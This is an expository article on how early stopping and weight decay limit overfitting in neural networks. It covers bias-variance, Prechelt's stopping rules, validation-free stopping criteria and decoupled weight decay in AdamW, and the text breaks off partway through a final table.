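# Early stopping versus weight decay: how training procedure and network size affect generalisation in neural networks

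## Overfitting and the ways to limit it

Early stopping and weight decay are two methods for keeping a neural network from overfitting. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the network's outputs match a set of labelled examples. A network overfits when it matches those examples well but does noticeably worse on new ones. Early stopping keeps the weights from the point in training where error on held-out data was lowest, either by ending training there or by going back to an earlier copy. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so a weight stays large only if it reduces the training error enough to offset the shrinking. Practitioners have used both since the early 1990s, often together.

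### Training, validation and test data

Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a chapter of an online textbook, distinguishes two errors. Training error is the average loss over the $n$ examples in the training set,

$$R_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big),$$

where $f$ is the fitted function and the loss $\ell$ measures how far a prediction lies from its label (the squared difference, for instance). Generalisation error is the expected value of the same loss on a fresh example from the same source. Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody has the source, only samples from it. Researchers therefore estimate it on a test set, a collection of examples that played no part in training. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. (Usage varies: Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*,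 give the name "generalization error" to the gap itself.) A wide gap is not always a bad sign, since the best deep networks often do far better on their training data than on held-out data. Test error is the thing to minimise.

Most training methods also have settings that someone must choose, such as the strength of the weight decay, and choosing them requires a third set of examples, the validation set. Ghojogh and Crowley (2019), in *The Theory Behind Overfitting, Cross Validation, Regularization, Bagging, and Boosting*, explain why the three sets must not overlap. If validation examples also appear in the training set, validation error keeps falling while the model overfits, which hides the overfitting. If they also appear in the test set, the final score is too good. Ghojogh and Crowley call this second mistake cheating and say it is very common in the literature.

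### Twenty-one noisy points

*Overfitting in Neural Nets* (Caruana, Lawrence and Giles, 2000) illustrates overfitting with polynomials of order 2 to 20 fitted to 21 noisy points. The points came from $y = \sin(x/3) + \nu$ at $x = 0, 1, \dots, 20$, with noise $\nu$ drawn uniformly between −0.25 and 0.25. The order-2 polynomial was not flexible enough to follow the sine wave, and the order-10 polynomial fitted well. The order-20 polynomial matched the training points but was badly wrong between them.

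An order-20 polynomial has 21 coefficients, one for each point, so it can pass through every point exactly, noise included. Halfway between the first two points, the noise displaces the curve by about 370 (one standard deviation), although the underlying sine wave stays between −1 and 1. Near the middle of the input range, the displacement is no larger than the noise. The coefficients that produce this behaviour are large and have opposite signs. Their contributions cancel at the data points but not elsewhere, which is one reason to suspect that a penalty on large weights might help.

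Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, split the error of such a fit into two parts. Suppose someone repeats the whole experiment many times, each time with a fresh training set $D$, and write $g(x)$ for the true average of $y$ at $x$ (here $\sin(x/3)$). Then

$$E_D\big[(f(x;D) - g(x))^2\big] = \big(E_D[f(x;D)] - g(x)\big)^2 + E_D\big[(f(x;D) - E_D[f(x;D)])^2\big].$$

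The first term is the squared bias, the error of the average fit, and the second is the variance, the scatter of individual fits around that average. An inflexible model has high bias because no setting of its coefficients brings it close to the true function, whereas a flexible model has high variance because its fit changes with every new draw of the noise.

Both terms are easy to calculate for the 21 points. The noise has variance $\sigma^2 = 0.5^2/12 \approx 0.021$, and a least-squares fit with $p$ coefficients has variance $\sigma^2 p/n$, averaged over the $n$ inputs. The last column below gives the expected squared error on new measurements at the same 21 inputs, so it leaves out the order-20 polynomial's large swings between them.

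| Order | Coefficients | Squared bias | Variance | Training error | Error on new measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.271 | 0.003 | 0.289 | 0.295 |
| 10 | 11 | under 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 21 | 0 | 0.021 | 0 | 0.042 |

Training error falls all the way down the table, while error on new measurements falls and then rises. The gap between them is $2\sigma^2 p/n$, which grows steadily with the number of coefficients. This is a special case of a formula that Ghojogh and Crowley derive, Stein's unbiased risk estimate, in which the gap equals

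$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial \hat{y}_i}{\partial y_i}.$$

Each term in the sum measures how far a fitted value $\hat{y}_i$ moves when its own label moves. For ordinary least squares, the sum is exactly $p$, the number of coefficients. In linear regression, it can be much smaller than $p$ if something other than the number of coefficients, such as weight decay or early stopping, restrains the fit.

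### Gradient descent, mini-batches and momentum

A simple neural network has one layer of hidden units between its inputs and its outputs. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function, and each output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values. A network with $d$ inputs, $H$ hidden units and $k$ outputs has $H(d+k)$ weights, ignoring constant terms. Unlike the polynomial's coefficients, the best weights have no closed-form solution, so training has to search for them step by step.

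The basic search is gradient descent. Write $w_t$ for all the weights after $t$ steps and $L(w)$ for the training loss. The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each step goes the other way:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \nabla L(w_t).$$

The factor $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. Geman and colleagues trained their networks this way, computing each gradient on the full training set.

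On large datasets that is slow, so most practitioners compute each gradient on a mini-batch $B_t$, a small random part of the training set:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \nabla L_{B_t}(w_t).$$

Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a mini-batch of training examples. The estimate is noisy, but it takes far less computation than the full gradient. An epoch is one pass through the training set, so with 50,000 images and mini-batches of 100, an epoch is 500 updates.

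Momentum carries a fraction $m$ of the previous update into the next one:

$$v_{t+1} = m\,v_t - \eta\, \nabla L(w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + v_{t+1}.$$

If the gradient stays constant, the update $v$ grows towards $-\eta\,\nabla L/(1-m)$. With $m = 0.9$, a common value, the weights eventually move ten times as far per step as they would without momentum.

Training usually starts from small random weights, so the number of steps, the step size and the momentum together limit how far the weights can move from their starting values. Lowering this limit also reduces the set of functions that training can reach.

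### Network size and the classical expectation

Capacity is the richness of the set of functions that a learning method can fit. A polynomial's capacity grows with its order, and the obvious counterpart for a network is the number of hidden units. Geman and colleagues ask, "How big a network should we employ?" A network with one hidden unit is likely to be biased because it can represent so few functions. Adding hidden units reduces the bias, and with enough of them the network can fit every training point, at the risk of high variance.

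They tested this on an artificial problem in which a sine curve divided the points in a rectangle into two classes. They trained networks of one to 15 hidden units on 100 independent training sets of 100 points each, and measured bias and variance directly. The best size depended on how noisy the labels were. When the curve alone determined the class, the network with 15 hidden units, the largest they tried, did best. When they blurred the boundary, so that points near it could fall in either class, the network with one hidden unit did best. At five hidden units on the blurred problem, variance contributed about 0.13 to the squared error and bias only 0.05.

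*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) sets out the general expectation about network size before testing it. As a network grows, its training error must fall. Its test error should follow a U-shaped curve, falling at first because the network can better approximate the true function, then rising because the data can no longer determine so many weights. The practical advice is therefore to keep the network small relative to the data or, according to the conventional wisdom reported in *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019), to use some form of regularisation (the general name for techniques against overfitting) once the parameters outnumber the examples.

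Parameter count is only a rough guide to capacity. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of kernel methods, which work with infinitely many parameters and control their complexity by other means. Capacity also depends on the range of values the parameters may take.

Modern networks have enough capacity to memorise their training data. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ parameters can reproduce any labels on $n$ examples, each with $d$ inputs. For 50,000 small colour images of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 103,000 parameters. They also showed that ordinary training finds such solutions. Using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they replaced all the training labels with random ones and trained an image network of about 1.65 million parameters. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training set and 9.78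 per cent on the test set, about what guessing would give.

### Explicit and implicit regularisation

If a network's size does not prevent overfitting, something else has to, and the methods are usually divided into explicit and implicit regularisation. Explicit regularisation deliberately changes the training objective or the update to favour simpler solutions. The standard example is the L2 penalty, which replaces the objective $L(w)$ with $L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$. Under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to weight decay. Implicit regularisation comes from the training process itself, which favours some solutions over others without an added penalty.

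Linear regression with more weights than training examples is the clearest case of implicit regularisation. Infinitely many weight vectors then fit the data exactly. Gradient descent started from zero converges to the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, although the loss does not penalise large weights. This happens because every gradient is a linear combination of the training inputs, so the weights never gain a component orthogonal to those inputs. Such a component would increase that sum without improving the fit.

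Early stopping is harder to classify as explicit or implicit regularization. It is a deliberate choice, which suggests explicit, but it doesn't change the loss. Zhang and colleagues call it implicit, as does *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Lecture slides by the machine-learning researcher Abu-Mostafa label it "Regularization through the optimizer!", which is perhaps the best short description. Sources also disagree about other techniques, such as dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Rudoler and colleagues count dropout as implicit, while *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) lists it with weight decay as explicit.

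Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Limitation of Characterizing Implicit Regularization by Data-independent Functions*, tried to define the difference between explicit and implicit regularisation exactly. In their definitions, explicit regularisation minimises some other function instead of the loss, while implicit regularisation replaces the search for a minimum of the loss with gradient descent (in the limit of very small steps) from a particular starting point. The two definitions overlap, because one can always write down some function that the endpoint of gradient descent minimises. It is more useful to ask whether there is a simple function, such as the size of the weights, that stays the same when the data change. Such a function exists for linear regression, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues constructed small nonlinear networks for which none exists.

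### Two controls and one validation set

Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* distinguishes early stopping from weight decay by what each method changes. Early stopping limits the number of training epochs without constraining the values of the weights, while weight decay changes the training objective by adding a term to the loss that penalises large weights.

Early stopping and weight decay both normally depend on the same held-out data. Neyshabur and colleagues used validation error to choose their stopping point and, in the experiments where they added weight decay, its strength $\lambda$. The right $\lambda$ can't be known in advance, as McGill University's course notes *Regularization* point out, and the value that gives the best training accuracy may well be the wrong one. Choosing $\lambda$ takes more computation, because each candidate value needs its own training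 run, whereas a single run passes through every candidate stopping point. According to course notes from Duke University, validation typically takes too much computation for deep learning, and people settle for a small default such as 0.01. If the stopping point is carefully chosen but $\lambda$ is left at a default, a comparison of the two methods mostly measures the difference in tuning.

In linear regression, stopping after a given time has almost the same effect as weight decay with a particular $\lambda$. In some other cases, neither method seems necessary. Caruana and colleagues trained a network with 151 weights to completion on the 21 noisy points above, without a penalty, and the fitted curve was smooth. Larger networks sometimes even generalise better than smaller ones, contrary to the classical U-shaped curve. These results raise the question of what prevents overfitting in a network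 that has more parameters than examples and could fit those examples with any labels. They also raise the question of whether it matters if the control is a limit on training, a penalty on the weights, or the size of the network.

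## Early stopping on a validation set

Early stopping is difficult because nobody can tell during a run whether a rise in validation error will last. It also leaves less data for training, since the validation examples must be held out.

### The procedure

A typical run has five steps.

1. Put the test set aside and split the remaining labelled data at random into a training set and a validation set. Prechelt, in *Early Stopping*, gives two to one as an example ratio.
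2. Train on the training set only, and measure validation error at regular intervals, such as every fifth epoch.
3. Whenever validation error reaches a new low, save a copy of the weights (a checkpoint) over the previous copy.
4. Stop once a fixed number of evaluations, the patience, have passed without a new low.
5. Restore the saved weights.

With a patience of five and an evaluation every five epochs, training stops 25 epochs after its best point. Patience only controls how long the search continues, because the result is always the best checkpoint so far. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Heuristics for Improving Generalization*, recommend training until the network is clearly overfitting and then going back to the best weights. This avoids most of the risk of stopping too soon, but takes more computation. A short patience can also end a run before a planned reduction in the step size.

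### Prechelt's three families of stopping rule

In the 1990s, most researchers chose their stopping rule ad hoc or watched the curve and stopped by hand. Prechelt defined and compared three families of automatic stopping rules. Let $E_{\text{tr}}(t)$ and $E_{\text{va}}(t)$ be the training and validation error after epoch $t$, and let $E_{\text{opt}}(t)$ be the lowest validation error up to that epoch.

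Generalisation loss is the percentage by which validation error exceeds its lowest value so far:

$$GL(t) = 100\left(\frac{E_{\text{va}}(t)}{E_{\text{opt}}(t)} - 1\right).$$

The rule $GL_\alpha$ stops at the first epoch where $GL(t) > \alpha$.

The progress quotient allows for the possibility that a rise is temporary, which is more likely while training error is still falling fast. It measures progress over a strip of $k$ epochs (Prechelt used five) as

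$$P_k(t) = 1000\left(\frac{\sum_{t'=t-k+1}^{t} E_{\text{tr}}(t')}{k\,\min_{t'=t-k+1}^{t} E_{\text{tr}}(t')} - 1\right),$$

which is how far the average training error in the strip lies above the minimum, in parts per thousand. The rule $PQ_\alpha$ stops at the end of the first strip where $GL(t)/P_k(t) > \alpha$.

The third family, $UP_s$, ignores the size of the rise. It stops when validation error has gone up in $s$ successive strips:

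$$E_{\text{va}}(t) > E_{\text{va}}(t-k) > \dots > E_{\text{va}}(t-sk).$$

$UP_s$ is similar to patience, but its count restarts after any fall in validation error, however small, whereas a patience counter restarts only when the error reaches a new low.

Suppose the lowest validation error so far is 0.200 and the current value is 0.206. The generalisation loss is 3, so $GL_2$ stops training but $GL_5$ does not. If training error over the last strip averaged 1 per cent above its minimum, $P_k = 10$ and the quotient is 0.3, so $PQ_{0.5}$ does not stop training either. If it averaged 0.4 per cent above, the quotient is 0.75 and $PQ_{0.5}$ stops training. None of these rules is certain to end a run, so Prechelt also stopped training when $P_k$ dropped below 0.1 or after 3,000 epochs.

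He tested 14 stopping rules on 12 real problems with between 214 and 7,200 examples each. He divided each problem's data into training, validation and test sets (50, 25 and 25 per cent) in three different ways, and used 12 network layouts with one or two hidden layers and at most 32 hidden units. He ran each combination of split and layout three times, twice with linear output units and once with sigmoidal ones, for 1,296 runs in total. He evaluated all 14 rules on every run, so differences between the rules do not come from different starting weights.

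The table gives averages for six of the 14 rules, with time and test error relative to $GL_2$. The last column shows the share of runs in which the rule reached the lowest validation error found by any of the 14.

| Rule | Training time | Test error | Found the lowest validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $UP_2$ | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| $GL_2$ | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| $UP_4$ | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
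| $GL_5$ | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| $PQ_3$ | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |
| $UP_8$ | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |

The slowest stopping rules train for about four times as long as the fastest one and lower test error by about 4 per cent in relative terms, for instance from 0.100 to about 0.096. Prechelt therefore advised using a fast rule unless such small gains are worth the time. Much of the extra training achieves nothing. Under $PQ_3$, the average run lasted about three times as long as it took to reach the weights it kept.

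The choice of family mattered less than how late the rule stopped training. The one clear exception was a problem where one of the three splits followed the chronological order of the examples. The $GL$ rules worked badly on it, but the slower $UP$ and $PQ$ rules worked well. Prechelt expected similar results only on tasks of roughly this size and difficulty, so the factor of four and the 4 per cent are not reliable estimates for a large modern network.

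### Why validation curves have several minima

One of Prechelt's validation error curves comes from a network with two hidden layers of four units each, trained on a glass-classification problem. The curve has 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400, and four of them were the lowest point up to that time. The first deep minimum came at epoch 45. The best came at epoch 205, where the error was only 1.1 per cent lower, so stopping soon after epoch 45 would have avoided most of the computation with little increase in error.

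The validation error curve is jagged partly because bias falls while variance rises. The fall in bias dominates early in training and the rise in variance dominates late. In between, they nearly cancel, so a small disturbance is enough to turn the curve up or down. Gradient descent causes such disturbances because it takes steps of finite size, and a step can have a much larger effect in one part of weight space than in another. The validation set also adds noise to the curve.

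Even a noiseless validation curve can have several minima. Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, cites a result of Baldi and Chauvin that the curve for a linear network with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs can have up to $n$ minima. In a linear network the error is a sum of parts, one for each direction in weight space, and training fits the directions at different speeds. Each part can fall and then rise at a different time, so the sum can dip more than once. Reed and Marks add that the curve may stay flat for a long time before a steep drop, so a short patience can stop training before the drop.

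### How precise a validation error is

Suppose a network's true error rate is 10 per cent and the validation set has 2,000 examples. The standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{2000}} \approx 0.0067,$$

or 0.67 percentage points. About a third of such measurements will miss the true value by more than that. Halving the standard error takes 8,000 examples, and getting it down to 0.1 points takes 90,000.

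Comparing two checkpoints from the same run is somewhat easier, because both face the same validation examples and much of the sampling error cancels. The remaining error depends on the examples that only one checkpoint gets right. If there are 40 of these (2 per cent of the set) and neither checkpoint is really better, each example is equally likely to favour either one. The difference in mistakes then has a standard error of $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$ examples, or 0.32 points. A dip of 0.2 or 0.3 points in validation error is therefore little evidence that the network has improved.

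Picking the lowest of many measurements also makes the result look better than it is. If 100 checkpoints all had a true error of 10 per cent, and their measurement errors were independent and normally distributed, the lowest measurement would on average be about 2.5 standard errors too low, so the best checkpoint would appear to have an error of 8.3 per cent. Real checkpoints share their validation examples, which reduces the effect. If every pair disagrees on 2 per cent of the set, the lowest measurement would on average be about 0.56 percentage points too low.

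In this example the chosen checkpoint is no worse than the others, but its score is misleading, so the final error should be measured on the test set. Noise can also lead to a worse choice. If an early checkpoint gets a low score by chance, the patience period may end before any later checkpoint beats it.

### The cost of holding data out

A larger validation set gives a more precise stopping point but leaves fewer examples to train on. In *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, Amari, Murata and colleagues worked out the best split for a network with $p$ parameters, given $n$ examples, where $n$ is much larger than $p$. They assumed that a "teacher" network of the same form had generated the labels, so that some setting of the weights is exactly right. They measured error by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer.

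Training to convergence on all $n$ examples then leaves an expected error of $p/(2n)$ above the unavoidable minimum. Suppose someone knew the perfect moment to stop each run. The excess error would be

$$\frac{p - \tfrac{1}{2}}{2n},$$

so perfect stopping saves as much as removing half a parameter. With 100 parameters, that is half a per cent of the excess.

Near the end of training, the weights approach their final value $\hat{w}$ along an almost straight line. In half of cases, they approach from the side away from the true weights, so every step brings them closer to the true weights and stopping early cannot help. In the other half, some earlier point on the line is closer to the true weights than $\hat{w}$ is. But with many parameters, the line is almost perpendicular to the direction of the true weights, so the earlier point is hardly any closer.

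In practice nobody knows the perfect moment, and a validation set has to find it. If a fraction $r$ of the examples goes into that set, the excess error becomes

$$\frac{2p-1}{4(1-r)n} + \frac{1}{4rn},$$

which is smallest at

$$r = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{2p-1}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2p}}.$$

For a network with 100 parameters, the best share of examples to hold out for validation is about 7 per cent. Even with this split, the excess error is about 14 per cent higher than after training to convergence on all the examples, so the held-out examples would have been more useful for training.

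Amari and colleagues tested the theory on a network with 108 parameters, averaging over at least 128 runs per setting. With more than about 30 examples per parameter, training on all the data without stopping early gave the lowest error, as predicted. With fewer examples, the networks overtrained, and early stopping helped a great deal. Most practical problems have fewer than 30 examples per parameter, so the result is a weaker argument against early stopping than it first seems.

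In a longer version of the work, *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation* (1997), Amari, Murata and colleagues advise against a single split for very small datasets, with about as many examples as parameters or fewer, because it wastes scarce data. They prefer regularisation or $k$-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into $k$ parts and uses each part in turn for validation.

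The formula for the best share should not be carried over to modern networks. For the image network with 1.65 million parameters that memorised random labels, it would set aside about 28 of the 50,000 training images. At 10 per cent error, 28 images give a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. The formula depends on having many examples per parameter, and this network has 33 parameters per example. (Stopping can also matter more when some labels are wrong, a case that the teacher network excludes.)

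The held-out examples need not be lost for good. Prechelt kept them out of training to get a clean comparison of the rules, but says that in a real application one would add them back and retrain from scratch once a stopping time is known. There are several ways to do this:

- Retrain on all the data for the same number of epochs. If the first run used 40,000 of 50,000 images in mini-batches of 100, then 30 epochs were 12,000 updates and would now be 15,000.
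- Retrain for the same number of updates, which here means 24 epochs instead of 30.
- Continue from the restored weights on all the data, and stop when the loss on the former validation examples has come down to the training loss at the original stopping point. This is cheaper, but the loss may never get there.

No held-out data remain to check which choice is right. A larger training set also has less noise to fit, so the best stopping point may come later than in the first run.

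### Which weights early stopping can select

Early stopping uses a validation set only to choose a point on the path that training takes through weight space. Reed and Marks see this as part of the reason early stopping works, because a network that starts with small weights computes nearly constant functions first, then linear ones, then increasingly nonlinear ones. An early point on the path is therefore a simple function. They suggest that early stopping may work less well when the starting weights are large or the training algorithm takes very large steps.

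For linear regression, Dodier, in *Geometry of Early Stopping in Linear Networks*, describes exactly where on the path training can stop. He uses gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for very small steps, in which the weights move at velocity $-\nabla E_{\text{tr}}$. By the chain rule, validation error changes at the rate

$$\frac{dE_{\text{va}}}{dt} = -\nabla E_{\text{va}} \cdot \nabla E_{\text{tr}}.$$

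Validation error stops falling when this rate is zero, so at a stopping point the two gradients are perpendicular. Let $w_{\text{tr}}$ and $w_{\text{va}}$ be the weights that best fit the training and validation sets, and let $M_{\text{tr}}$ and $M_{\text{va}}$ be the matrices $X^\top X$ of their inputs. The condition becomes

$$(w - w_{\text{tr}})^\top M_{\text{tr}} M_{\text{va}} (w - w_{\text{va}}) = 0.$$

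This equation usually describes an ellipsoid that passes through both $w_{\text{tr}}$ and $w_{\text{va}}$. If both matrices are multiples of the identity, the ellipsoid is a sphere whose diameter is the line segment from $w_{\text{tr}}$ to $w_{\text{va}}$.

Validation error falls while the weights are outside the ellipsoid and rises once they are inside. Training always moves the weights toward $w_{\text{tr}}$, which lies on the ellipsoid's surface, so there are three possible outcomes. If the weights enter the ellipsoid on the way, early stopping selects the point of entry. If they stay outside until they reach $w_{\text{tr}}$, validation error never rises and training runs to the end. If they start inside, validation error rises at once and early stopping selects the starting weights.

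Dodier fixed one training set of 20 examples and one starting point, then drew 1,000 validation sets of 20 examples each. Training stopped partway in 701 cases, never started in 288 and never stopped in 11. So with a validation set this small, a rule that stops at the first rise in validation error returns an untrained model more than a quarter of the time.

Dodier also found that, to a good approximation, the most probable stopping point does not depend on the size of the validation set. It is the point an infinitely large set would select, which is the best one on the path. A larger set only reduces the scatter around it. For nonlinear networks, the perpendicular condition still holds, but the surface may have dents or come in separate pieces. Dodier warns that results for linear models may not carry over.

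### Stopping without a validation set

A rule that found the stopping point from the training data alone would remove the need to hold out examples. The oldest such rule is the discrepancy principle, which stops training when the training error falls to the variance of the label noise. Suppose each label is $y = g(x) + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Even the true function $g$ then has a mean squared error of about $\sigma^2$ on the training set, so a model whose training error is well below $\sigma^2$ must be fitting noise.

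Nguyen and Mücke (2026), in *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks*, refine this rule for regression. The raw training error is too noisy to compare with $\sigma^2$, because the noise in $n$ particular labels can easily differ from its average by $\sigma^2/\sqrt{n}$. An earlier fix by Celisse and Wahl multiplies the residuals by a smoothing matrix $L_T$, which keeps mainly the directions that training would fit within time $T$. Their rule stops at the first $t$ for which

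$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert L_T (y - f_t) \rVert^2 \le \frac{\sigma^2 N(T)}{n},$$

where $f_t$ holds the model's predictions and $N(T)$ is roughly the number of directions that the smoothing keeps. It tends to stop too early if $T$ is badly chosen. Nguyen and Mücke avoid having to choose by requiring the inequality to hold for a whole series of values, $T = t, et, e^2t$ and so on up to about $n$.

They prove that the error at the stopping time shrinks with $n$ at the best possible rate, even when the smoothness of $g$ is unknown. The rule does need $\sigma^2$, either known or estimated from the data. The proof extends to one-hidden-layer networks wide enough to behave almost like linear models on fixed features, and the method also picks a sufficient width. However, the experiments, on simulated data and a dataset of concrete strengths, used only kernel methods and random-feature models (linear models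 on fixed nonlinear features), not trained networks.

Jahn, Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle*, apply the plain version to stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size, on linear problems with one example per update. Their rule stops as soon as

$$\lVert Xw_k - y \rVert \le C\sqrt{n}\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a known bound on the noise level and $C$ is a safety factor above one. Under conditions on the data, the step size and the smoothness of the solution, they prove that the error in the weights is of the best possible order.

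The safety factor $C$ matters a lot because random sampling of examples keeps the residual above the level that full gradient descent would reach, so a threshold barely above the noise may be out of reach. At the largest step size the theorem allows, $C$ has to exceed 4/3. In one simulated design with that step size, 98 per cent of runs with $C = 1.01$ had not stopped when the computing budget ran out, while every run within the theorem's conditions stopped. All the simulations were linear, and none used a network.

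Rademacher complexity leads to another kind of rule. It measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels of $+1$ and $-1$, and it gives an upper bound on the error on new data. For a linear model with weights $a$ and feature vectors $h_i$, Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, use the bound

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |a^\top h_i - y_i| + \frac{2C\lVert a \rVert}{\sqrt{n}},$$

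plus a constant, where $C$ now bounds the typical length of a feature vector. As training proceeds, the first term falls and the second rises with the weights. The rule stops at the first minimum of the sum, or slightly before it, and one can calculate that time without running the training. The second term is in effect a penalty on large weights, although it only sets the stopping time and leaves the training loss alone.

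This rule doesn't require knowing the noise level, and its only assumption about the data distribution is that inputs and labels are bounded. But it fails when there are more features than examples, because the calculated stopping time is then close to zero. It can also fail when there are fewer features than examples. On simulated heavy-tailed data with 256 features, the calculated time was zero for 512 examples. For 16,384 examples it was 45 steps, close to the measured best of 46.

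Hoang and colleagues tested the rule on only part of a network. They trained a small network with four hidden layers of ten units on pairs of handwritten digits, froze the hidden layers, and refitted the ten output weights from zero on 10,000 examples. For the digits 3 and 5, the rule gave a stopping time of 342 steps, and test loss was lowest at 356. For 0 and 1, the figures were 415 and 418. The calculated times were accurate, but there was almost no overfitting to prevent. For 3 and 5, test loss was 0.1166 at the calculated time and 0.1172 after training to convergence. In the 1990s, Prechelt had noted the same restriction in a method by Wang, Venkatesh and Judd, which also needed no validation set but applied only to networks where just the output weights are trained.

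Label Wave, a 2025 method, picks the stopping point from changes in the network's predictions on its training examples. According to Nguyen and Mücke, it has extensive experimental support but no theoretical guarantee yet.

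## Weight decay

Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero at every training step, which changes the path they take, whereas early stopping only determines which point on the original path is used.

### From the L2 penalty to a shrinking update

With an L2 penalty, the objective is $L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$. The gradient of the penalty is $\lambda w$, so a step of gradient descent becomes

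$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\big(\nabla L(w_t) + \lambda w_t\big) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t).$$

The penalty therefore multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step and leaves the gradient term unchanged. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, both common for image networks, the factor is 0.99995. A weight that did not affect the loss would lose about 2 per cent of its value in an epoch of 391 steps. The weights stop changing when the decay and the gradient of the loss cancel, at $-\nabla L(w) = \lambda w$. The same algebra holds for mini-batches, with $L_{B_t}$ in place of $L$.

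### Why the two differ under Adam

Adam, the optimiser behind most language models, gives each weight its own step size. It keeps a running average $\hat g_t$ of each weight's recent gradients and another, $\hat r_t$, of their squares, and then updates

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat g_t}{\sqrt{\hat r_t} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division makes the steps similar in size for all weights, however large or small their gradients.

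If the loss includes an L2 penalty, its gradient $\lambda w$ enters both of Adam's averages. Adam divides it by $\sqrt{\hat r_t}$, as it does the rest of the gradient, so weights with large gradients decay much less. For example, if two weights both equal 1, their typical gradients are 1 and 0.01, and $\lambda = 0.001$, the penalty shrinks the first by about $0.001\eta$ per step and the second by about $0.1\eta$, a hundred times as much.

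Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that no penalty coefficient removes the difference. If an optimiser with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the gradient by a matrix $M_t$, a penalty with coefficient $\lambda'$ subtracts $\eta\lambda' M_t w$ from the weights, while decay subtracts $\eta\lambda w$. These are equal for every $w$ only if $M_t$ is a multiple of the identity, so that every weight has the same step size.

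Their remedy, AdamW, computes both averages from the loss alone and applies the decay separately:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat g_t}{\sqrt{\hat r_t} + \epsilon}.$$

Decoupled weight decay shrinks every weight at the same rate. If Adam divided each gradient by a constant $c_i$, this decay would be equivalent to a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i c_i w_i^2$, which constrains weights with large gradients most. In practice the divisors change at every step, so the equivalence is only approximate.

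Loshchilov and Hutter compared the two versions on CIFAR-10 with a residual network (a deep image network in which each block of layers adds to its input instead of replacing it). Adam with the best L2 penalty did about as well as Adam with none. Adam with decoupled decay (AdamW) did better under all three step-size schedules they tried, and lowered test error by a relative 15 per cent. It often reached a lower training loss too, but its test error was lower even when training losses were similar.

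Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes (2021), in *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, found no such gain on language and reinforcement-learning tasks once they had tuned the L2 penalty well. They attribute the problem with the L2 penalty to Adam's running averages, where the penalty's gradient can overwhelm the loss gradient. They argue that decoupling mainly makes tuning easier. Poor tuning does not obviously explain the CIFAR-10 result, though, because Loshchilov and Hutter searched over both the step size and the penalty.

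### The memory of decoupled decay

Write $u_t$ for the direction of the AdamW step, $-\hat g_t/(\sqrt{\hat r_t}+\epsilon)$. Applying the update $T$ times gives

$$w_T = (1-\eta\lambda)^T w_0 + \eta\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}(1-\eta\lambda)^k\,u_{T-1-k}.$$

An update made $k$ steps ago now counts for a fraction $(1-\eta\lambda)^k \approx e^{-\eta\lambda k}$ of its original size. After $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps it counts for 37 per cent, and after three times as long for 5 per cent. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size*, describe the weights as an exponential moving average of recent updates. With $\tau = 1/(\eta\lambda)$, the AdamW step is

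$$w_{t+1} = \Big(1-\frac{1}{\tau}\Big)w_t + \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{u_t}{\lambda},$$

an average of the quantities $u_t/\lambda$ with a memory of about $\tau$ steps. Even if every update pointed the same way, the weights could not grow past $u/\lambda$.

The effect of $\lambda$ therefore depends on the step size and the length of the run. According to *Straight to Zero* (2025), the usual value for language models is 0.1. The table shows the effect of that value in four runs with a constant step size.

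| Step size | Steps in the run | Memory, in steps | Weight of the first update relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 10,000 | 33,000 | 74% |
| 0.0003 | 100,000 | 33,000 | 5% |
| 0.003 | 10,000 | 3,300 | 5% |
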